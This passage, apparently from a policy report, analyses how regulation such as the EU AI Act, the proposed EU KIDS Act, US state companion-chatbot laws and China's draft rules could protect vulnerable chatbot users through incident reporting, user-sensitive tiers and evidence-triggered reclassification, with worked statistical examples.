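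The reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. After that, it still won't cover chatbots in a lower tier, such as the invented companion Wren, even if a user's psychosis gets worse. The provider of a lower-tier system may therefore never have to file the reports that would show the system belongs in the high-risk tier.

As a partial exception, some suppliers of general-purpose models must report serious harm to mental health, but a supplier may never hear about a user harmed by an app that another company built on its model. Regulators will also learn of harm from lawsuits, complaints and news stories, but these won't allow fair comparisons between groups.

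American law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, whatever the device's risk class. Legislators could require the same of chatbot providers without imposing the other high-risk duties, and reporting would cost fairly little for a provider whose product rarely hurts anyone.

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to operators of companion chatbots, whether or not the chatbots are legally classified as high-risk. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not include identifiers or personal information about users.

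This covers the products that Article 73 misses, but the number will be hard to interpret. It is a count of referrals, not injuries, so a company will appear to have a worse problem if it improves its detection of suicidal users, and will look safe if its detection is poor. The law also doesn't require a breakdown by age, so a rise among teenagers could disappear in the total. Counting referrals in broad age bands would not identify anyone on a large service, and would at least show which age groups the referrals concern.

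### What a useful report would include

A report that could reveal harm to one group of chatbot users would need most of the following fields.

| Field | Why analysts need it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version and month | Replies can change with every update | Low, unless the case has been in the news |
| Type and severity of harm | Self-harm and a lost afternoon should not count equally | High, because it may reveal an illness or a suicide attempt |
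| Age band | It allows the simplest subgroup search | Low if the bands are wide, but checking ages may require identity documents |
| Relevant illness or crisis | It could reveal danger to people with psychosis or eating disorders | Very high, since health data are sensitive and could affect work or insurance |
| Hours of use and age of the account | They help to separate vulnerability from heavy use | Moderate, because they reveal habits |
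| Main use of the chatbot | It shows whether groups differ in what they use it for | Moderate, and high if the use is sexual or therapeutic |
| Relevant part of the conversation | It shows what the chatbot wrote | Very high, and it may expose friends and relatives too |
| Who sent the report | It helps to find duplicates and judge reliability | Moderate, because a parent's report may expose what a teenager said in confidence |

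Chatbot providers have an advantage over doctors in reporting harm because they can fill in the chatbot's version, the account's age and the hours of use automatically, and don't have to rely on anyone's memory of the conversation. The user's health is the hardest part of the report to fill in. Many people in a first episode of psychosis have no diagnosis to report, and a provider that guesses from their messages will sometimes be wrong. If users learn that the company passes such guesses to a regulator, they may also stop telling the chatbot that they are ill, which would make its replies more dangerous.

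The fields reveal more about a person in combination than separately. "Aged 13 to 17" describes millions of people, but "aged 13 to 17, recovering from anorexia, in hospital in March" might let a classmate recognise the person. Yet combinations often matter. Of the cases the EU's drug safety committee discussed, 59% involved more than one characteristic, such as age and an illness. Mahaux and colleagues advise against searching spontaneous reports for such combinations because the details are too often missing.

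A regulator could keep the full reports confidential and publish only totals, leaving out any group with fewer than, say, ten cases. This would protect privacy fairly well, but outside researchers could not see a new danger to a small group until ten cases had been reported. Until then, the regulator's own analysts would have to look for it in the full reports.

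## Classifying by type of user

Once trials or reports show that a product endangers one group, a regulator can name that group in the rules. User-sensitive classification is any scheme in which the tier or the duties depend on who uses the system. The three ways to design one differ mainly in how much the provider has to know about its users.

### Three designs

With group tiers, a regulator puts one product in different tiers for different groups of intended or foreseeable users, as the FDA did with ECT machines. The companion chatbot Wren could be high-risk for people under 18 and stay in the lower tier for adults. Its provider would have to check ages or sell two versions.

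A worst-case tier regulates the whole product at the level its most vulnerable foreseeable users need. Wren would be high-risk for everyone because its provider can foresee that some teenagers and some people with psychosis will use it, and nobody would have to identify those users.

Triggered duties leave the product in a single tier but add duties whenever the system detects a vulnerable user. If the man with psychosis sent messages that suggested a delusion, Wren might have to stop agreeing with him about the neighbours and encourage him to see a doctor. This approach works only as well as the detector. Its sensitivity is the share of vulnerable users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it does not flag.

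The invented chatbot with one million users illustrates the trade-offs. Its 20,000 vulnerable users suffer 40 of the 50 serious harms a year. Suppose again that the extra duties halve the risk for anyone they cover, and that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Design | Vulnerable users covered | Other users covered | Harms prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group tiers, if the provider sorts users perfectly | 20,000 | 0 | 20 |
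| Worst-case tier | 20,000 | 980,000 | 25 |
| Triggered duties | 18,000 | 9,800 | 18 |

The worst-case tier prevents the most harm and requires no information about users. It suits duties that other users would hardly notice, but not ones that remove something they want. Group tiers look nearly as good in the table, but that result depends on sorting every user into the right group.

### User groups in product and medical law

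These designs have a precedent in EU product safety. EU countries warn each other about dangerous consumer goods through Safety Gate, and the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for the system sort consumers into three types. Very young children and people with extensive disabilities are "very vulnerable", older children and people with reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities are "vulnerable", and everyone else is an "other" consumer. An assessor imagines several ways the product could injure someone, rates each for probability and severity, and normally gives the product the highest resulting risk level.

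This is close to a worst-case tier. An assessor who applied the method to the meal plan would write one scenario for the dieter and another for the person recovering from anorexia, and the worse one would set the level. The method also gives each scenario a probability, so a far-fetched one can't dominate the result. Unlike the AI Act's tiers, Safety Gate deals with products already on sale, when authorities may have an actual injury to assess.

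One example of group tiers is a framework for medical software that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published in 2014. It has four risk categories, based on how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's output matters to the decision. One sign of a "critical" situation is that the intended patients are fragile with respect to the disease, as children may be. The framework also treats a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without a professional's support. This moves software that diagnoses a serious condition from category III to category IV, the highest.

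The rule about lay users fits chatbots well because it addresses use without a doctor, whom the FDA relied on in its ECT order. However, the framework is only guidance, and it takes into account the patients the manufacturer intends to serve, while a general chatbot has no intended patients.

American law draws a similar line between patients and clinicians. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision software from medical device law, provided that it advises health professionals and lets them review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. Software that gives the same advice to patients doesn't qualify, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk apps. The distinction depends on what users know, so it would group a doctor with an eating disorder with other clinicians, even though that doctor may be more vulnerable to harm.

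### The pregnancy letters

The FDA has also abandoned a scheme of this kind. From 1979 it required most prescription drug labels to carry a letter, A, B, C, D or X, for use in pregnancy. The letters combined a drug's risk with the quality of the evidence and the drug's benefits, but many doctors and patients read them as a scale of rising danger. A drug could get a C because it had harmed animal fetuses or because nobody had tested it on pregnant animals. Oral contraceptives got an X largely because they have no benefit during pregnancy.

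The FDA decided that the letters were misleading and began replacing them in June 2015 with written summaries of the risks and the data behind them. A chatbot tier for "people with depression" could mislead people in the same way. If regulators put chatbots in the top tier for this group because nobody had studied how chatbots affect them, the public might conclude that chatbots make depression worse, and some people might stop using one that was helping them.

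The FDA dropped the letter grades, but drug labels still have a section on pregnancy, with more information than before. The episode suggests that regulators should not reduce a group's risk to a single grade that patients will read as advice. This concern applies less to a tier that only determines which tests a company must run.

### The EU KIDS Act

The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, contains the most ambitious user-based rules for chatbots in Europe. Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", as Roeingh explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026). They would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are small firms, monitor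 them afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

The duties apply unless the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating someone's age. A provider therefore can't avoid the duties by not asking users their age. In effect, the rule assumes the worst case, that the user is a minor, until the provider establishes otherwise.

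The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce the chatbot rules. Wren's provider would have to assess and monitor risks, much as the provider of a high-risk system does, but Wren would stay in its lower tier under the Act. Legislators can thus give providers duties to protect a particular group of users without changing the tiers.

The ban on creating dependency will be hard to apply. Roeingh points out that a lonely teenager may find real comfort in a companion. If Wren tells the 14-year-old that it missed her, that could be ordinary friendliness or one of many steps towards reliance. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so an average across all minors is misleading too. Providers have to predict these effects before release.

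The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts but let them use chatbots through tools that their parents control. Parents may not know enough about their children's AI use for this to work. Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026) reports a French survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, most of which don't allow children under 13. The European Parliament had earlier wanted a stricter rule for companions, with a minimum age of 16, or 13 with parental consent, according to its press release *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

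The proposal is still far from law. Public feedback closed on 26 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, are working on their positions. Some governments dislike central parts of the proposal. Estonia rejects age limits, and Germany is among those with doubts about making parents prove custody, as Ströbele Romero reports in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (2026).

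Ireland, which chairs the Council's negotiations, has circulated a first set of changes. Meineck (2026) reports in *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* that they would add to the safety exception on memory. Chatbot providers would keep and use a minor's sensitive data if it pointed to a serious risk such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or psychosis, and would send early warnings to the child's guardians. Signs of risk would trigger this duty, but the law is age-based, so it would not cover adults with the same symptoms.

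### State laws on companion chatbots

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson compare them in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Ten of the twelve have extra duties for minors, such as blocking sexual content, avoiding rewards for longer use and giving parents control over screen time. Most of these duties apply only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. This gives providers some incentive not to find out, although "reason to know" should cover a provider that ignores signs of age, such as a user's mentions of eighth-grade homework. Colorado and Georgia reduce the incentive by requiring providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age. Georgia requires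 this only where it is proportionate to the risk of access to sexual content.

Connecticut's law bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This resembles a risk tier for a group of users, since the same chatbot can be legal to offer to adults and illegal to offer to minors, regardless of what it says to a particular child.

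New York was one of the two states without extra duties for minors, but its governor signed a second law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. They include flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, according to the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objects that several of these terms are vague and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Her worry is fair, because praising a child's poem could count as flattery, and a provider that fears a lawsuit may stop its chatbot from doing so.

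California took another approach in September 2026. Its new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit. A vague term causes fewer problems in a law like this, because the developer can explain its interpretation to an auditor before anyone sues.

Adults get some protection too. All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require providers to detect when users of any age express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer them to crisis services. Several also cover severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response to repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires providers to base that response on clinical best practice.

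### China's draft and the people left out

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 that went further in protecting adults. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. For elderly users, the draft would also forbid services from imitating their relatives. The consultation closed in January 2026, so the draft is not a reliable guide to current Chinese law.

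The three jurisdictions would treat two of Wren's users as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | 14-year-old | Man with psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | The provider has not established that the user is over 18 | Covered | Covered until he proves his age |
| Most state duties for minors | The provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | Covered if there are signs of her age | Not covered |
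| New York's October law | The user is under 18 | Covered | Not covered |
| State crisis protocols | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Covered if she does so | Covered if he does so, but a delusion alone is often not enough |
| China's draft | Signs of extreme emotion or dependence, or explicit talk of suicide | Covered, with a special mode for minors | Covered if the provider recognises his state |

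The American protocols therefore cover adults in a suicidal crisis, but they do little for adults whose trouble is slower or quieter, such as a widower who talks to a companion all night or a man who calmly explains that his neighbours are spying on him. The KIDS Act has the same gap once a user turns 18. A 17-year-old who depends on a companion can prove her age a few weeks later, switch its memory back on and be just as dependent.

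The person recovering from anorexia is slightly better protected in the states whose protocols include eating disorders, but only if the messages reveal the illness. Most of the state laws also cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which may exclude a plain meal planner.

### Checking age

Age is the preferred trigger partly because providers can check it. European officials distinguish between verifying an exact age and estimating it, for example from behaviour or bank card details, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Social networks would have to verify new users' ages and estimate existing users' ages. Chatbots would also have to use some form of age assurance.

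The Commission's age verification app relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The chatbot would receive confirmation of whether the user is old enough, but not the user's name or birth date. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, takes a similar approach by defining an "age signal" as machine-readable information on whether a user has turned 18. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state's new law requires providers to offer several methods of checking age, including at least one that works without government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards.

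These methods can check a user's age with fairly little loss of privacy. No comparable method exists for mental health, so a provider has to infer vulnerability from what the user types and will make many more mistakes.

### Detecting a rare condition

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of Wren's users is in a suicidal crisis, and its detector has the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity as before. Among 100,000 users, 100 are in crisis.

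| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged users who really are in crisis is

(prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)] = 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%

So about 11 people get a false alarm for each person in crisis whom the detector finds. A response to these alarms is worthwhile on average if it helps a person in crisis more than 11 times as much as it harms someone who is fine. Showing a helpline number and asking "Are you safe right now?" easily meets this standard. A user who is fine can dismiss the message in a few seconds, and it might save the life of a user in crisis.

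Refusing service would probably fail. Wren would turn away 999 people who were in no danger, some of whom had been writing a sad song or asking how to support a friend. Refusal might not even help the 90 flagged people who were in danger, because they would lose someone to talk to at the worst moment. The ten people the detector missed would receive the same service as before.

The Irish proposal to warn guardians falls in between. With this detector and this prevalence, about 11 of every 12 families who received a warning would have a child who was not in crisis. Many parents would accept that to catch the twelfth case, but a teenager whose parents punish her after a false alarm would find it much harder to accept.

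Wren could greatly reduce false alarms by following up each flag with a question or a review by trained staff. If this second check was as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, 81 people in crisis and about 10 others would still be flagged. The flags would be right 89% of the time, but 19 people in crisis would be missed instead of 10. It therefore makes sense to offer help after one flag and to keep more drastic steps, such as contacting a relative, for cases that a person has reviewed.

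Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If Wren tested everyone once a week and each result was independent, about 41% of healthy users would get at least one false alarm within a year. In practice the false alarms would be concentrated on fewer people, because someone who writes horror stories will set off the detector repeatedly. Most users would be unaffected, but a few would find Wren unusable if each flag led to a refusal.

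The same detector would do much better with a common trait. If 10% of Wren's users were minors and it recognised them with equal accuracy, 91% of the users it flagged would be minors. This is a good statistical reason for legislators to start with age, though it doesn't show that minors are the users in most danger.

### Objections to sorting users

The first worry is profiling, because a provider can't protect vulnerable users without looking for them. Meineck notes that the Irish draft gives providers contradictory tasks, to respect young people's privacy and to scan their confidential conversations for signs of mental distress. The best reply is that a chatbot already has to process each message to answer it. The greater intrusion comes from storing the result of the scan, passing it on or using it to sell things, and a law can forbid all three.

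This reply works for a response within one conversation, but it is weaker for anything that requires memory. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening to a chatbot that has no record of them the next day. Legislators disagree about whether chatbots should keep such information. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the state's new law would stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information about a minor's health, while the Irish draft would have them keep it when it points to serious danger. Keeping the information for a short period, and using it only for safety, seems a better compromise than keeping it permanently or not at all.

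A label such as "possible psychosis" could also stigmatize a user and do lasting damage if it reached an employer or an insurer. With 11 false alarms for each real case, the label would usually be wrong. But triggered duties don't require a lasting label. Wren can stop endorsing a delusion because of what the man has just written, without recording a diagnosis. A worst-case tier requires no labels, since everybody gets the same protection.

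Adults may also resent being protected. Someone who enjoys a companion chatbot that says it missed them harms nobody, and a dieter has a right to a strict menu. Legislators can respect this by having protections on by default and letting adults switch them off. But a man in a first psychotic episode may be least able to judge whether he needs the protection, and he may switch it off because of a delusion about who designed it. A rule that users cannot switch off is easier to defend when it restricts only the chatbot, for example by stopping it from confirming a delusion, and leaves the user free to do as he likes.

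These rules could also shut vulnerable people out of useful tools. AI companions seem to make some lonely people feel better, at least for a while, and a cautious company may find it cheaper to block people with depression than to serve them safely. Age checks can exclude people for reasons unrelated to their vulnerability. Critics of the KIDS Act fear that protecting people by age alone may further exclude disabled users, migrants and undocumented people, according to Euronews' *The EU wants to protect children online. What about everyone else?* (2026).

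The remedy is to regulate how the chatbot behaves rather than who can use it, wherever possible. Under the Commission's proposal, an adult without identity papers who failed an age check could still use Wren, but would get the version for minors. That is inconvenient and somewhat insulting, but much better than being denied access. Rules could also forbid providers from refusing service because of a suspected illness, unless they can show that no safer version would work.

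Finally, people will evade the rules. LaCasse notes in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that Australian teenagers found fairly easy ways around their country's social media ban. Users who want to avoid a crisis message can learn which words trigger it. This is worse than giving a false birth date, because they may then hide their distress from everyone. Even if a system treats everyone as a minor by default, a minor could get around this by borrowing an adult's phone.

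Some evasion is tolerable if the rule still protects most of the people it is meant for. A 14-year-old who has to borrow her brother's phone each evening to get around a rule will probably still use Wren less. Users also hide more when the consequences are worse. Few people will disguise their messages to avoid seeing a helpline number, but many will to avoid a call to their parents or the loss of their account. Mild responses therefore reduce both evasion and the harm from false alarms. Users can evade protections that apply to everyone only by switching to another chatbot, so providers should use such protections wherever healthy adults would barely notice them.

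## Changing a system's tier as evidence arrives

Rules for named groups protect only people whose vulnerability legislators knew about when they wrote the rules. Dynamic classification changes a system's tier when monitoring data cross a stated threshold, so it can respond to vulnerabilities discovered later. The companion chatbot Wren, for example, could start in the lower tier and move to the high-risk tier if too many of its users were harmed.

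A tier can be dynamic (change over time) without being user-sensitive (differ between users), or the reverse. A law can also combine the two, for example by raising Wren's tier only for minors once harm among minors passes a limit.

A trigger based only on average harm would repeat the main fault of fixed tiers, because harm to a small vulnerable group hardly affects the average. So the trigger has to be based on harm within each group, even if the new tier applies to everyone.

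### The parts of a dynamic rule

A dynamic rule must specify what data to collect, what triggers a change of tier, who decides, what happens in the meantime, and how a product can return to a lower tier.

| Part | Possible rule for Wren | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reports of serious harm, with the user's age band and the chatbot's version | Any relevant reports or documented allegations |
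| Trigger | Seven reports in eight weeks from a group of 20,000 users | A comparison with the risk of listed uses, without a number |
| Decision-maker | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Interim measures | Extra testing and reporting during the investigation | No provisional tier |
| Way back down | Evidence that a new version is safer | Removal of the whole use from the list |

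### How Articles 7 and 112 work

Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses in Annex III by delegated act, a legal act it adopts under a power granted by legislators. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

According to *Amendments to Annex III* (RGPD's web copy of the article), the Commission must consider the harm a system has already caused, "significant concerns" about likely harm, and the system's benefits. Reports to national authorities can provide evidence of past or likely harm. The Commission can therefore respond to evidence about vulnerable users, but it doesn't have to act, however strong the evidence is.

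Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission's power to adopt such acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of uses, but it only has to review the eight areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The timetable doesn't set a level of harm at which a system's tier must change. The evidence can also be old by the time a review appears. The Commission's first review came out almost a year after the last incidents it analysed.

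The Commission can remove a use from Annex III if it no longer poses significant risks and its removal would not reduce the overall level of protection. The second condition is hard to meet if read strictly, because removing duties usually removes some protection.

The Act makes it easier to move an individual product down a tier than up. The provider of a listed system can use Article 6(3) to argue that its product poses no significant risk. There is no equivalent procedure for moving a single unlisted product, such as Wren, into the high-risk tier. Authorities can act against a dangerous product, and the AI Office can order systems it supervises to be withdrawn or recalled, but these measures don't change a product's tier.

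### What a rule for companion chatbots would require

Education is one of the eight areas, so the Commission could use a delegated act to list a new kind of tutoring software if it found enough risk. Companionship doesn't fit any of the areas, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to list companion chatbots in general.

Amendments don't have to wait until 2028. Article 112 also requires the Commission to propose them when necessary, taking into account AI's effects on health and safety, though for now it has chosen to monitor companion chatbots. Legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, but they were working against an August deadline. A disputed rule on companion chatbots could take much longer.

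A new entry for AI companions would still put them in a fixed tier. To let the tier change as evidence arrives, legislators would have to specify in the law what triggers a change and let an authority make it without another amendment. They would also have to require incident reports from providers in the lower tier, who may otherwise never have to file any.

Products already on sale when the high-risk duties begin are exempt, so unless legislators made an exception, a new high-risk entry might not cover the product whose harm prompted it. Wren would probably lose its exemption at its next major update, which would give its provider a reason to postpone the update even if it made Wren safer.

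### The scenario-based model

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) propose assigning tiers to realistic scenarios instead of broad fields of use. The same system could then be rated minimal risk in one scenario and high risk in another. They wrote before the Act was final, but its basic tiers have not changed.

The risk model comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, and from later research on climate risk. It combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability with "response", meaning existing measures that reduce the risk, such as data protection law. An assessor also considers how factors interact. For example, biased data are more dangerous in an opaque system, where the bias is hard to spot.

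The model accounts for the user by counting age, health, income and education as sources of vulnerability. However, vulnerability affects only the severity of harm, and likelihood depends on the hazards and the response. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), which adapts the same climate model to AI, makes the same division. This division fits the meal-plan case poorly, because the person recovering from anorexia is more likely to be harmed and the harm is likely to be worse.

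That fits the meal-plan case poorly, because the person recovering from anorexia is more likely to be harmed and the harm is likely to be worse.

A matrix then converts likelihood and severity into a tier. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, which is too wide for rare harms. In the earlier example of a chatbot with one million users, the yearly risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500 would both fall in that band. Even the most severe harm in that band counts only as limited risk, so the matrix would keep the chatbot out of the high-risk tier for both groups. Narrower bands would fix this, and Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in the matrix differently.

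The second step checks whether the tier is proportionate:

weight = (interference × value of the system's purpose) ÷ (importance of protection × value of what is at risk)

Interference means how much the tier's duties hinder the system's purpose. Its score is 1 for the minimal tier, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for unacceptable. The importance of protection uses a similar scale. Novelli and colleagues suggest that the result should lie between 1 and 4. A lower result means the tier is too soft, and a higher one means it is too strict.

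Suppose companionship and health have equal value, so that those two terms cancel out. Suppose also that protection scores 4 for the man with psychosis and 1 for the healthy adult. Wren's results would be:

| Tier | Man with psychosis | Healthy adult |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.25, too soft | 1, acceptable |
| Limited | 0.5, too soft | 2, acceptable |
| High | 1, acceptable | 4, acceptable |
| Unacceptable | 4, acceptable | 16, too strict |

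Only the high-risk tier is acceptable for both users, so the formula can justify a single tier even when users face different dangers. But the result depends heavily on the scores. If protecting the man scored 2 instead of 4, the limited tier would also be acceptable for both. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can set binding numerical values for fundamental rights in advance.

They think assigning tiers by scenario is the least practical use of their model. It seems more feasible to them for companies to use it to manage their own risks or contest a high-risk label. They warn that detailed assessments could deter companies from deploying AI in the short run, and suggest starting with only a few companies. In the long run, they expect better-fitting tiers to reduce compliance costs. The model can incorporate new monitoring data, but it doesn't specify what should trigger a reassessment.

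### A test for "significant risk"

Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, suggests how courts could interpret "significant risk" in Article 6(3) for recommender systems. Courts would consider how much the system's output weighs in a decision, how easily people can reverse the outcome, how well they can understand the recommendations, and how much control they keep. A university course recommender might not pose a significant risk under this test, because students can consult the full catalogue and change courses later. Software that rejects job applications before a person sees them would pose a significant risk.

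These factors describe the system's influence, not the user's traits. Wren would do fairly well on most of them, since users can ignore its replies and close the app, although its pleas for users to stay count against it. But a man in a psychotic episode may be much less able to close the app than a healthy adult. A court could assess control and reversibility separately for vulnerable users, but Nannini's examples don't do this.

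The test can also only release listed systems from the high-risk tier, so it could not raise Wren's tier. As Nannini points out, the Act denies the exception to any listed system that profiles people. This makes it hard for courts to apply the test to most recommender systems without a change in the law. Nannini does recommend taking later changes into account, such as an update that makes a system harder to understand.

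### How soon a trigger could fire

Suppose Wren has 20,000 vulnerable users, and 1 in 1,000 of them would suffer serious harm each year without Wren. Wren adds a risk of 1 in 500. These figures are invented.

- Background cases: 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 a year
- Added cases: 20,000 ÷ 500 = 40 a year
- Total with Wren: 60 a year

In eight weeks, the regulator would expect about 3.1 cases if Wren were harmless (20 × 8 ÷ 52) and 9.2 if it adds the risk (60 × 8 ÷ 52). The actual number varies by chance. If cases occur independently, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of at least seven cases is

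P(7 or more) = 1 − Σ (e^−λ × λ^k ÷ k!), summed from k = 0 to 6

where λ is the expected number. For a harmless chatbot this is 3.8%, which satisfies a one-sided 5% test. An alarm at six cases would be too sensitive, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. If Wren does add the risk, the probability of reaching seven is 81%. This is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real danger.

If people report only 5% of cases, the same numbers take 20 times as long to accumulate.

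| | Every case reported | 5% reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year without added risk | 20 | 1 |
| Reports a year with added risk | 60 | 3 |
| Time needed for the test | 8 weeks | 160 weeks, or about three years |

Detection time also depends on whether the reports identify the vulnerable group. Suppose Wren has another 980,000 users with a background risk of 1 in 10,000 and an added risk of 1 in 100,000. If the regulator could see only the total, detection would take about 19 weeks with full reporting and about seven years with 5% reporting.

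These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the regulator knows the size of the group, its background risk and the share of cases that people report. Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. A harmless chatbot tested in six consecutive eight-week periods would have about a one in five chance of causing at least one false alarm. A trigger of this kind is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not to impose the full high-risk duties immediately.

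### Certainty for providers

If a system's tier can change after launch, companies lose some of the certainty that fixed tiers give them. A small provider might design Wren for the lower tier and then be unable to afford to meet the requirements of the higher one.

Preset thresholds reduce uncertainty about when a system will change tier. If the law states how many reports within a given period trigger new duties, and what those duties are, a provider can track its own figures and prepare. The Digital Services Act already works this way with its threshold of 45 million users, although a company can predict its user numbers more easily than rare injuries. A notice period would also help. Providers would start cheap safety measures at once and complete expensive paperwork later.

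Fixed tiers create a different risk for investors. Novelli and colleagues argue that companies may avoid the EU market if their duties can't be reduced when technical progress makes a system safer. A dynamic rule would allow lighter duties, provided that systems can move to a lower tier in practice.

### Too few reports or too many

A trigger based on reports gives providers a reason to discourage reporting, which would be another form of the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. Wren's provider could hide its complaint form or make it long. If 2.5% of cases reached the regulator instead of the expected 5%, the chance of detecting the danger within 160 weeks would fall from 81% to 18%.

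Regulators can counter this by accepting reports from users, families and hospitals, and by auditing providers' records. The AI Office can already fine companies under its supervision for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, but these fines don't discourage companies from withholding information it hasn't requested. A stronger rule would move a provider to the higher tier if it failed to supply the required data, so that providers would no longer benefit from hiding reports.

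Publicity creates the opposite problem. If a widely reported death raised the share of cases that people report from 5% to 15%, a harmless chatbot would generate three reports a year instead of one. That is the pattern the regulator expects from a dangerous chatbot, so the false-alarm rate over 160 weeks would rise from 3.8% to 81%. Counting only harms that people reported before the news broke would help, as would using hospital records, which doctors keep regardless of the news.

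Such checks take time, and vulnerable users may be harmed in the meantime. A provisional tier is a reasonable compromise, since its duties would be useful if the alarm is real and tolerable even if it is false. When the trigger fires, the provider would have to test Wren's replies to vulnerable users, report more often and fix obvious faults. These duties would expire after, say, six months unless the authority confirmed the danger.

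To confirm that a chatbot is dangerous, the authority should read the reported conversations rather than simply wait for a second alarm. Requiring seven reports in each of two consecutive periods would cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 700, but it would miss a third of chatbots as dangerous as Wren.

### Updates that make the data stale

Three years of reports might cover many versions of a chatbot. If each version lasted six months and people reported 5% of cases, a dangerous version would generate only 1.5 reports on average. An alarm with a false-positive rate below 5% would require three reports, so it would detect the dangerous version only 19% of the time. If people reported every case, the alarm would almost certainly detect that version. The objection is therefore very strong when reporting is poor, but good reporting makes it much weaker.

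The tier should apply to the product across all its versions, or a provider could escape it with a trivial update. After a real improvement, the provider should be able to request the lower tier, and eight weeks of complete reports could support that request. If the added risk were still 1 in 500, the chance of seeing four cases or fewer would be only 5%, compared with 80% if there were no added risk.

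Showing that the added risk is below the earlier example's high-risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 is far harder. For this group, the threshold is two extra cases a year on top of the usual 20. Even if every case were reported, a test with the same error rate and power would take about 33 years to show that a harmless version was below it. A rule that required such proof would keep safe products in the high-risk tier for decades. The decision to move a product down would have to depend mainly on independent tests of its replies to vulnerable users, with continued reporting in case the tests missed something.
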